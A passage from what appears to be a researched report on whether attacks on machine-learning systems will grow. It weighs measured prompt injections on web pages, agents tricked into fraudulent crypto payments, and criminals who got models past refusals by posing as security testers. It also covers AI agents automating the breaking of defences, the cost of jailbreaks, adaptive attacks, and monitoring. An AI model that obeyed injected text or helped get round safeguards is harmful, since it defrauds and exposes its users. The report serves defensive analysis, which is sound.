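Injections were also rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion archived pages, or about one in 124,000, though they call the phenomenon widespread. An agent that visited pages at random would seldom encounter an injection, but attackers can work to get a page into the search results that agents use.

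Very few of the injections would have worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarise pages containing the injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the hidden instructions most often, at up to 8% of the time. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

These counts probably miss the most capable attackers. Searching for known phrases finds people who copied them, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of what Khodayari and colleagues found. The search would miss anyone who wrote a subtler instruction. It also couldn't cover emails, private documents or most social media. The phishing study in the last section had a similar weakness.

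#### Whether malicious attempts are increasing

Google scanned several monthly versions of the same kind of archive and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, the number would roughly triple in a year. But three months is a short period, and Google published the percentage without the counts. Most of the injections came from individual website owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

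Security companies that look for malicious sites find a larger share of harmful injections. In Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), the most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6% of cases), but other aims included destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Attempts to make a system run harmful commands were only about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Unit 42 used its own security monitoring rather than a general web archive, which probably explains much of the difference. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also reports financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys, though ten examples can't show how common any of these are.

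#### Reviewers, employers and recommendations

People have also used hidden text to get better treatment from AI systems that judge them. Unit 42 found a scam advert for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all apparently meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed advert checker.

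Job applicants and academics have tried the same thing. Unit 42 mentions earlier reports of CVs with hidden "hire me" instructions and academic papers with hidden requests for positive reviews. It also found a personal website with hidden text instructing AI systems to rate its owner "extremely qualified". Khodayari and colleagues counted 48 injections promoting job candidates, on 23 hosts, and 502 demanding positive reviews of some kind, on 85 hosts. The true number of job applications with hidden text could be much higher, because most people send their CV directly to an employer instead of publishing it.

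A job applicant has a strong reason to add a line of hidden text to an application. Doing so takes almost no effort, and success could bring a job. An applicant who is caught will probably lose only an application that might have failed anyway. It would be hard for any perturbation to offer as much for so little effort and risk.

Businesses have even clearer reasons to influence recommendations. Microsoft (2026) studied buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Some of these prompts also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including a seller of security products and companies in health, finance and law.

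Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. The companies had reputations to lose and presumably thought the risk was small. They also spent little, because ready-made tools for adding the prompts were freely available. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own. The fifty examples come from one company's email data and can't show how much business anyone gained.

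#### Attempts to take money

The clearest attempts at theft came in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In one, attackers built a fake documentation site for a programming tool and pushed it up the search results. Hidden text on the site told visiting coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, attackers imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and added hidden text telling agents to treat the fake site as the real one.

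Zscaler tested both sites with its own agent, running it on 26 language models in turn. With four of the models, the agent made the fraudulent payment. Two other models rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference to compare it with, but every model identified the fake when Zscaler provided the genuine site.

Four in 26 is about 15%. If agents used all 26 models equally often and could all make payments, 1,000 visits would bring the attackers about $460. Real income would probably be much lower, since most agents can't pay. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that he suspected the attackers had chosen small amounts, from $1 to $5, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

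The attackers' cryptocurrency account had received some payments, but none for the amount that the site requested, so there is no evidence that any agent outside Zscaler's tests paid the attackers. The site also tried to defraud human developers, so its owners weren't depending on agents for income.

Other attackers have asked for more. Unit 42 found hidden instructions on two sites for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and other pages designed to make agents donate money or buy running shoes. One $5,000 payment would be worth more than 1,600 of the $3 payments, but an agent's owner is much more likely to have blocked payments of that size, or to notice one and complain.

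Criminals may also have begun selling tools for attacking AI systems. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint found prompt injection tools on closed criminal forums, some of them sold by subscription. Sellers presumably expect buyers, so this is a better sign of growing interest than a count of pranks. The report doesn't show that the tools work or that anyone has made money with them.

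#### Rising incentives or simple methods

Prompt injection is evidence for both, but much stronger evidence for simple methods. Almost all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found just ordered the model to abandon its task and do something else. Unit 42 classified 85.2% of the techniques it saw as social engineering, such as pretending to have special authority. None of these reports describes an attacker who calculated a gradient.

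Attempts can increase without the rewards rising, because people will try an attack that costs almost nothing to set up even if it rarely succeeds and pays little. A better sign of rising incentives would be attackers spending more on each attempt. There are some modest examples, such as the effort to push the fake documentation site up the search results, the 24 variations in one advert and the tools on criminal forums. All date from December 2025 or later, which fits Google's view that more capable agents are becoming more valuable targets.

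Attackers can use handwritten prompt injection in place of optimised inputs. The growth of such prompt injection therefore supports the idea that attackers will target models more often, but weakens the idea that they will need optimised inputs to do so.

### Ordinary crime pays more too

When a bank lets an agent move money, a password that controls the agent becomes more valuable to criminals, as does any other means of getting into the account. The higher reward may lead them to put more effort into the methods they already know.

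AI can also reduce the work these familiar routes require. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* describes an alleged campaign against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. According to the security company Straiker, criminals used AI agents to collect passwords and customer data and to get into bank accounts with little human involvement. The criminals persuaded the models to help by posing as authorised security testers, and used existing attack code when a model refused.

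Nobody has independently verified the account for all the alleged targets, and the 400 organisations were targets, not confirmed victims. If the account is broadly right, the criminals used AI to do a larger amount of ordinary hacking. They also manipulated some models, but they did so with a false story. Google expects automation to make prompt injection easier, which is quite plausible, but the same automation would also make attackers' other methods easier.

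#### When better security moves attackers to the model

The argument that attackers will gain more from attacking models is stronger where companies have blocked easier attacks. If a bank stops stolen passwords from working, criminals who used to buy them will look for another method. They may attack the bank's machine learning model if that would be profitable.

The invented example from the section on when an attack is worth making shows why. The adversarial attack there needed 1,000 uses to recover its development cost and 1,400 to become more profitable than the substitute. If better security cut the substitute's chance of success from 10% to 5%, the adversarial attack would become the better choice after about 1,090 uses. But even if security stopped the substitute completely, the adversarial attack would need 1,000 uses to break even. An attacker who could expect only 500 uses would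 give up or find a different victim.

Better security elsewhere can push attackers towards a model only if attacking the model is already profitable, or nearly so. This shift seems most likely for identity checks, where each success can be worth thousands of dollars. If banks reliably detected prepared video and forged documents, a criminal would have to defeat the face recognition model or give up a very profitable business. It seems least likely for road signs, since people will always be able to knock them over.

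The same thing could happen within prompt injection. In tests, two fairly easy measures greatly reduced the success of plain hidden text: preserving the page's structure and giving the agent a trusted site for comparison. If developers adopt such measures widely, attackers will need something better than a copied sentence, and they might eventually turn to optimised inputs.

So far, attackers whose simple trick fails have mostly tried another simple trick. When Manus caught their first attempt, the Salt Labs researchers tried different disguises until one got through. The scam advertiser put many versions of the same message on one page, presumably hoping that at least one would work. Attackers can keep guessing like this as long as defenders leave gaps, and they may not need gradients until guessing takes longer than computing them.

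### Malware and market share

People who expect attacks on AI to grow sometimes point to the history of computer viruses. For many years most personal computers ran Windows, and most malware targeted it. Macs had relatively little malware, and one common explanation was that there were too few Macs to be worth attacking. Mac malware became more common as Macs did. By the same reasoning, attackers would ignore AI agents while few people use them and start attacking them once enough people do.

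A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a criminal can write malware for only one of two systems, at the same cost and with the same gain per infected computer. The smaller system has a market share s and no protection. The larger one has a share of 1 − s, and its security software blocks a fraction d of attacks. The smaller system is the better target when:

s > (1 − d)(1 − s), which is the same as s > (1 − d)/(2 − d)

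If the security software blocks nothing, the smaller system has to reach half the market before it becomes the better target. If the software blocks 80% of attacks, a share of about 17% is enough, and if it blocks 95%, just under 5% is enough. So attackers can move to a new target well before it dominates the market, especially if the old one is well defended.

The model leaves a lot out, including that criminals can attack both systems, that smaller systems have some protection, and that malware for an unfamiliar system costs more to develop. It also gives each new computer the same value to a thief. This is roughly true of agents that can make payments, but an additional self-driving car adds very little to what a thief can earn by altering a stop sign.

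More importantly, we can learn from this history where attackers went, but little about how sophisticated their methods became. Criminals who moved to Macs could use much of what they already knew, such as how to persuade people to install a harmful program. If attackers follow users to AI agents in the same way, they will bring familiar frauds. The fake licence key and the imitation of DeBank fit this pattern, since both were old scams with some text added for machines.

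### Earlier forecasts

People have forecast a wave of attacks on machine learning for years. The best-known forecast, Gartner's for 2022, was badly wrong. As Apruzzese and colleagues quote it, Gartner predicted that 30% of all cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, model theft or corrupted training data.

Gartner's original wording was apparently narrower, referring to 30% of "AI cyberattacks". This is much harder to check because it depends on what counts as an AI cyberattack. If the term means attacks on AI systems, the three methods cover so many of them that 30% would be unsurprising. If it includes any crime that uses AI, such as deepfake fraud, 30% looks far too high. Even if the forecast had been correct, companies would have learned little from it about adversarial examples, which were only one of the three methods.

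Sceptics have a mixed record as well. In 2017, Lu and colleagues raised the possibility that adversarial examples would have little practical impact. Researchers soon made them work from many viewpoints, yet criminals still haven't found much use for them. The sceptics underestimated the technology but were nearly right about its impact, probably because that impact depended more on what attackers stood to gain than on what the technology could do.

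Google now expects prompt injection on the web to grow in both scale and sophistication "in the near future". This forecast is more cautious than Gartner's and better supported, including by a measured increase and a plausible economic reason. The July campaigns against coding agents and cryptocurrency users are consistent with it. But it gives no date or number, so almost any increase would confirm it. Google could make it easier to test by repeating its scan every few months and publishing the number of malicious injections per billion pages. The amount of money agents had sent to attackers would be a more important figure, but only the companies that run the agents or process their payments are likely to know it.

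## Whether the obstacles will weaken

Higher rewards will lead to more adversarial attacks only if attackers can use the extra money and skill to overcome the practical obstacles. They can clearly overcome some of them. In 2017 researchers disagreed about whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from many viewpoints, and by the following year several teams had done it. But attackers using their method still can't control the weather on the day of an attack or stop a passer-by from removing the stickers.

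### One-off and recurring obstacles

Once somebody has found a method, built a surrogate model or simulated the light on a street, attackers can often reuse that work, so later attacks need less preparation. Other obstacles return with every attack, because the attacker has to put up another pattern, hope for good conditions and risk getting caught.

One-off effort can improve an attack only up to a limit. In the first section's example, a printed pattern had a 70% chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps, so it worked 24% of the time. If research perfected the two steps that an attacker can work on at home, printing the pattern and fooling an unfamiliar model, the attack would work 49% of the time. Any further gain would have to come from the other two steps.

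| Obstacle | When it arises | What would reduce it | How the defender can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a method | Once | Published research, AI agents that adapt it | Change the defence so that the method needs rework |
| Getting a good surrogate model | Once per version of the target | Better public models, combining several surrogates | Keep parameters secret, retrain often |
| Simulating viewpoints and light | Once per type of scene | More realistic 3D models, tests with the real camera | Change the camera or how the system processes its pictures |
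| Getting through the rest of the system | Once per version of the target | Tests on a complete copy of the product | Add independent checks, change their settings |
| Weather, distance and angle on the day | Every use | Bolder patterns, choosing the moment | Combine many views and several kinds of sensor |
| Putting the pattern in place | Every use | Sending a digital file instead | Inspect signs, guard entrances |
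| Getting caught | Every use | Attacking from abroad, innocent-looking patterns | Keep logs, verify accounts, prosecute |
| Not knowing whether an attempt worked | Every attempt | Buying or renting the product, indirect clues such as response times | Withhold scores, limit queries, delay reactions |

An attacker who sends files doesn't have to deal with weather or physically place anything. If the target is also a product that anyone can buy and that rarely changes, most of the remaining obstacles only have to be overcome once, so effort should remove much of the difficulty. Effort helps much less with attacks that use stickers on road signs. Defenders can also make attacks harder by updating their systems, because each new version makes attackers repeat work they would otherwise do only once.

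### AI agents that do the skilled work

Much of an attack's fixed cost is expert time, which AI agents may make cheaper. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples by themselves in *AutoAdvExBench*. They started from 612,495 research papers, found 211 with a suitable defence and public code, and got the code from 46 of them running, which gave them 51 real implementations. They added 24 simplified, homework-like implementations from a Google self-study course.

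The agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures that stay within the budget. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half its original level.

| Attacker | Simplified defences | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

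The last two rows come from a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*. One chart in the earlier version gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 17% on real code instead of 13%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

The agents failed mostly because of ordinary programming problems. Carlini and colleagues split the task into four stages: run the defended model, rewrite it so that the agent can calculate a gradient, take one step along the gradient, and take many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that weren't in that version. Better programming skills would prevent many of these failures without any new ideas about attacks.

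Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. By comparison, Carlini, a leading expert in breaking defences, said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, that he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked.

AI agents can also improve the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of existing attacks on language models and a fixed computing budget, and let them invent and test new ones without human involvement. The resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods at prompt injection and at jailbreaking (getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse). Agents without the library did significantly worse, so the agents that had it seem to have relied heavily on earlier work.

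The agents in both projects had much more access than most criminals would. They could use the parameters of the models they attacked, and the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* also had the defence's code. The results are therefore good evidence that AI will make it easier to find a method, but weak evidence about the other obstacles in the table.

An attacker without the target's parameters still needs a surrogate. The best public models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but this gap may offer little protection, because a surrogate only has to process images similarly to the target. The attack that succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra used public image encoders, which can't answer questions.

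### What each side pays for computing

Attackers also need much less computing than defenders. The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. With w for the model's parameters and the rest of the notation from the first section, the developer's problem is:

minimise over w the average of: max L(w, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

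The maximisation inside is the attacker's problem, and the developer has to solve it again for every picture on every pass through the training data. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) therefore divides the computing cost into two parts:

C_adv = C_train + C_search

C_train is the cost of updating the model, and C_search is the cost of finding attacks to train on.

As a rough example, suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 pictures, going through them 100 times and attacking each picture in ten steps every time. If each attack step and each update counts as one gradient calculation, training takes 55 million calculations. An attacker who has the finished model's parameters and takes 100 steps to alter one picture needs only 100. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Meyers, 2025), found a similar imbalance in practice, where an attacker could spend pennies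 to compromise models that cost several dollars to train.

These ratios somewhat overstate the attacker's advantage. The developer does the computing once to protect the model on every input, while an attacker who wanted to alter 550,000 pictures separately would need as much computing as the developer used. Computing is also often a small part of the total cost. In the phishing contest, for example, labour probably cost far more than queries.

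Increasing the amount of computing that optimisation requires doesn't help much if an attack that requires less still works. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared two ways to jailbreak language models. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of text that makes the model comply, while JailBroken uses ready-made tricks of wording. Increasing the model's size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against GCG but left the model nearly as vulnerable to JailBroken. For the same amount of computing, the larger model was 18 times as exploitable by JailBroken as by GCG.

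Defenders can, however, make attacks much more expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be broken for less than $300, and breaking Grok in its weakest area cost only $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no jailbreak that worked across the board for less than an estimated $14,000. All four models were in use in the same month, so the price of an attack depended heavily on the safeguards each company had chosen. A well-funded attacker could still afford $14,000, and jailbreaking a chatbot is a different task from fooling a camera.

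### Robust accuracy since 2018

If defences were improving quickly, attackers would have to work harder each year. The longest record of defences' progress is RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. It measures robust accuracy, the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly under attack, mainly using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The figures below are for small photographs with ten possible labels, where the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

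| Year | Best robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |
| April 2026 | 73.71% |

The best score rose by almost 22 points in the two years to 2020, but by less than 8 in the next four. Carlini said that progress looked roughly linear when AutoAttack came out in 2020, and he thought one could almost project a score of about 90% by the time of his talk, four years later. Instead, he said, progress had reached a plateau, after more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years. "Plateau" is a little strong for 2020 to 2024, when scores still rose slowly, but it fits the period since. The best score on RobustBench for a harder set of photographs, with 100 labels, is only 42.66%.

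The slow progress has also taken a lot of computation and data. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading model, training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million synthetic pictures, compared with 50,000 pictures in the original training set. The model's score of 73.71% may be closer to the best possible score than it appears, because some of the attacks that still fool the model also fool people.

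*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with undefended models to measure how much accuracy robust models give up on ordinary pictures. For the ten-label photographs and the budget used above, they were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. On ImageNet, a much larger set of everyday photographs, the gap was 8.52 points. If all errors are equally harmful, the formula from Raff and colleagues implies that losing 7.59 points from a model with 96% accuracy is worthwhile for a company only when at least about 8% of its inputs are attacks. The ten most robust models for the ten-label photographs did better, but they were still 5.85 points less accurate than the best undefended model.

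These scores are for attackers who have full access to the model but can make only small changes to the input. Carlini suggested that defending against such attackers may have been too hard a problem. Many real attackers have less access but can make much larger changes. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence that nobody has fixed the underlying weakness than of how often attacks on a particular product would succeed.

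### The advantage of moving second

Researchers who publish a defence usually test it against existing attacks. Other researchers then read how it works and design an attack specifically for it. Since the published model can't change in response, its measured robustness can only stay the same or fall.

Some defences fail almost at once. In his talk, Carlini attacked one published that year at a leading computer security conference. When he ran the researchers' own attack, the model's accuracy went up. This suggested that the attack was changing the pictures in the wrong direction, so he reversed it by changing one character of the code. The model, which had classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, then got only 5% right under attack.

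RobustBench records less dramatic cases. One 2021 defence scored 71.28% in the standard test but only 64.20% against an attack prepared on the model the defence was built from. Another defence, MeanSparse, scored 75.28%, which would lead the table, until a later attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Plain adversarial training has held up much better. The photograph classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 got 45.8% of pictures right in their strongest test, and their method scores 44.04% on RobustBench.

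A defence that withstands one kind of attack may fail against others. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. In the worst cases, the models did worse than random guessing.

The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another team that beat all eight prompt injection defences it tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) reduced the resources adaptive attacks need by having a language model improve the injected text over a small number of attempts. Its adaptive attack regained some success against four of five defences that had stopped almost all fixed attacks on an agent. The exception was Progent,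 which restricts what the agent may do with its tools and so doesn't need to recognise every malicious sentence.

A company that runs a live system can respond to an attack, which the publisher of a fixed model can't. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) proves that this difference matters for at least one artificial task. In that task, an attacker can defeat every published model that runs on limited compute. But no attack transfers to an active defender who uses extra compute when answering, about the square root of the amount used in training. Nobody has shown that the result applies to a product such as a malware detector.

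In practice much depends on speed. Suppose it takes an attacker a days to develop a working attack and the defender b days to notice and block it, after which the attacker starts again. The attack then works for this share of the time:

b / (a + b)

If an attacker takes 30 days to develop each attack and the defender takes 10 days to block it, the attacker has a working attack 25% of the time. If AI agents cut the development time to 3 days, this rises to 77%, and the defender would have to respond within a day to bring it back to 25%. AI may speed up defenders too, so attackers won't necessarily gain overall.

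Defenders may find it harder to speed up, though. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that a small team can demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, while a company may have to redesign hardware or alter a whole production system to stop it. An email service can change its filter on its own servers, but a carmaker has to test any change to its sign detector for safety and then install it on every car.

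### Retraining

Many companies retrain their models anyway, because the data changes. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested whether retraining also disrupts attacks. They built three intrusion detectors and retrained them daily on a mixture of old and new network traffic, with no adversarial examples. The attacker had full access to one day's model and could directly change the numbers that model received. The table gives the detectors' accuracy against an attack that used many small steps.

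| Detector | No attack | Attack on the current model | Model retrained once since | Model retrained twice since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Linear classifier | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A single round of retraining therefore removed most of the attack's effect, but some of the remaining damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The ordinary neural network caught virtually all malicious traffic before the attack and only 50.1% during it. It caught 89.6% after one round of retraining and 86.1% after two. About one malicious connection in seven still got through after the second round, which could be enough for an intruder who only needs to get in once.

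The attacker in this test also did not try to account for retraining. An old copy of a model can still serve as a surrogate for the new one, and an attacker with several old copies could look for a perturbation that fools them all. Similarly, when Gmail's file-type model was retrained, attackers could recover most of their lost success by using more surrogates. The test also covered only three days of traffic. After a year of accumulated data, one more day would presumably change the model much less, so old attacks might last longer.

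Retraining probably does nothing against the blind changes that elShehaby and Matrawy consider most practical, such as adding random padding to network traffic, because these changes don't depend on the model's parameters. But blind changes are unreliable and can even make malicious traffic easier to detect, and the attacker usually gets no feedback on whether they helped. Some researchers have tried to infer a detector's decisions from response times and processor load, but these signals also vary for unrelated reasons, and an administrator may notice the attack in the time it takes to collect enough of them. In another published attack, researchers trained a surrogate model on traffic from infected computers but assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data.

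### Sensors, monitoring and human review

Adding a second sensor can make an attack much harder, depending on how the system combines the results. Suppose an attack fools a car's camera 50% of the time and its laser scanner 10% of the time, independently. If the car reacts when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attack that hides an obstacle has to fool both sensors and succeeds 5% of the time. An attack that creates a false obstacle has to fool only one, and succeeds 55% of the time. If the car reacts only when both sensors detect an obstacle, these two figures swap. Designers therefore have to decide which error is more dangerous. A car's memory for signs involves a similar tradeoff, since it makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. A second sensor also has to measure something relevant. A laser scanner can detect a flat object by the road, but may not be able to read the speed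 limit on it.

Monitoring works differently, because it limits how many times an attacker can use the same attack. If the defender notices each use with probability s, and blocks the attack permanently the first time, the attacker gets 1/s uses on average. Leaving out any punishment, the attack is profitable only if:

s < (pG − c) / F

In the invented example, the adversarial attack earned an average of $50 per use and had a fixed cost of $50,000. The defender could make it unprofitable by noticing just over one use in 1,000. If AI agents cut the fixed cost to $5,000, the defender would have to notice one in 100, and at $500, one in ten. The share of uses the defender must notice therefore rises by the same factor as the fixed cost falls.

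Human reviewers can provide some of this monitoring. They can catch an attack without seeing the perturbation, because the model's wrong answer is usually obvious when the attack was subtle enough to leave the content unchanged. But they can check only a small share of a large service's decisions. A service that makes a million decisions a day and has people check 2,000 at random would notice 0.2% of attacks. That would be enough to stop the attacker who paid $50,000, but stopping the one who paid $5,000 would take more than 10,000 checks a day. Reviewers could notice more attacks with the same effort by concentrating on large payments, new accounts and customers' complaints. A second model could check every decision much more cheaply than people can, but it would miss many of the same attacks if it relied on the same features as the first.
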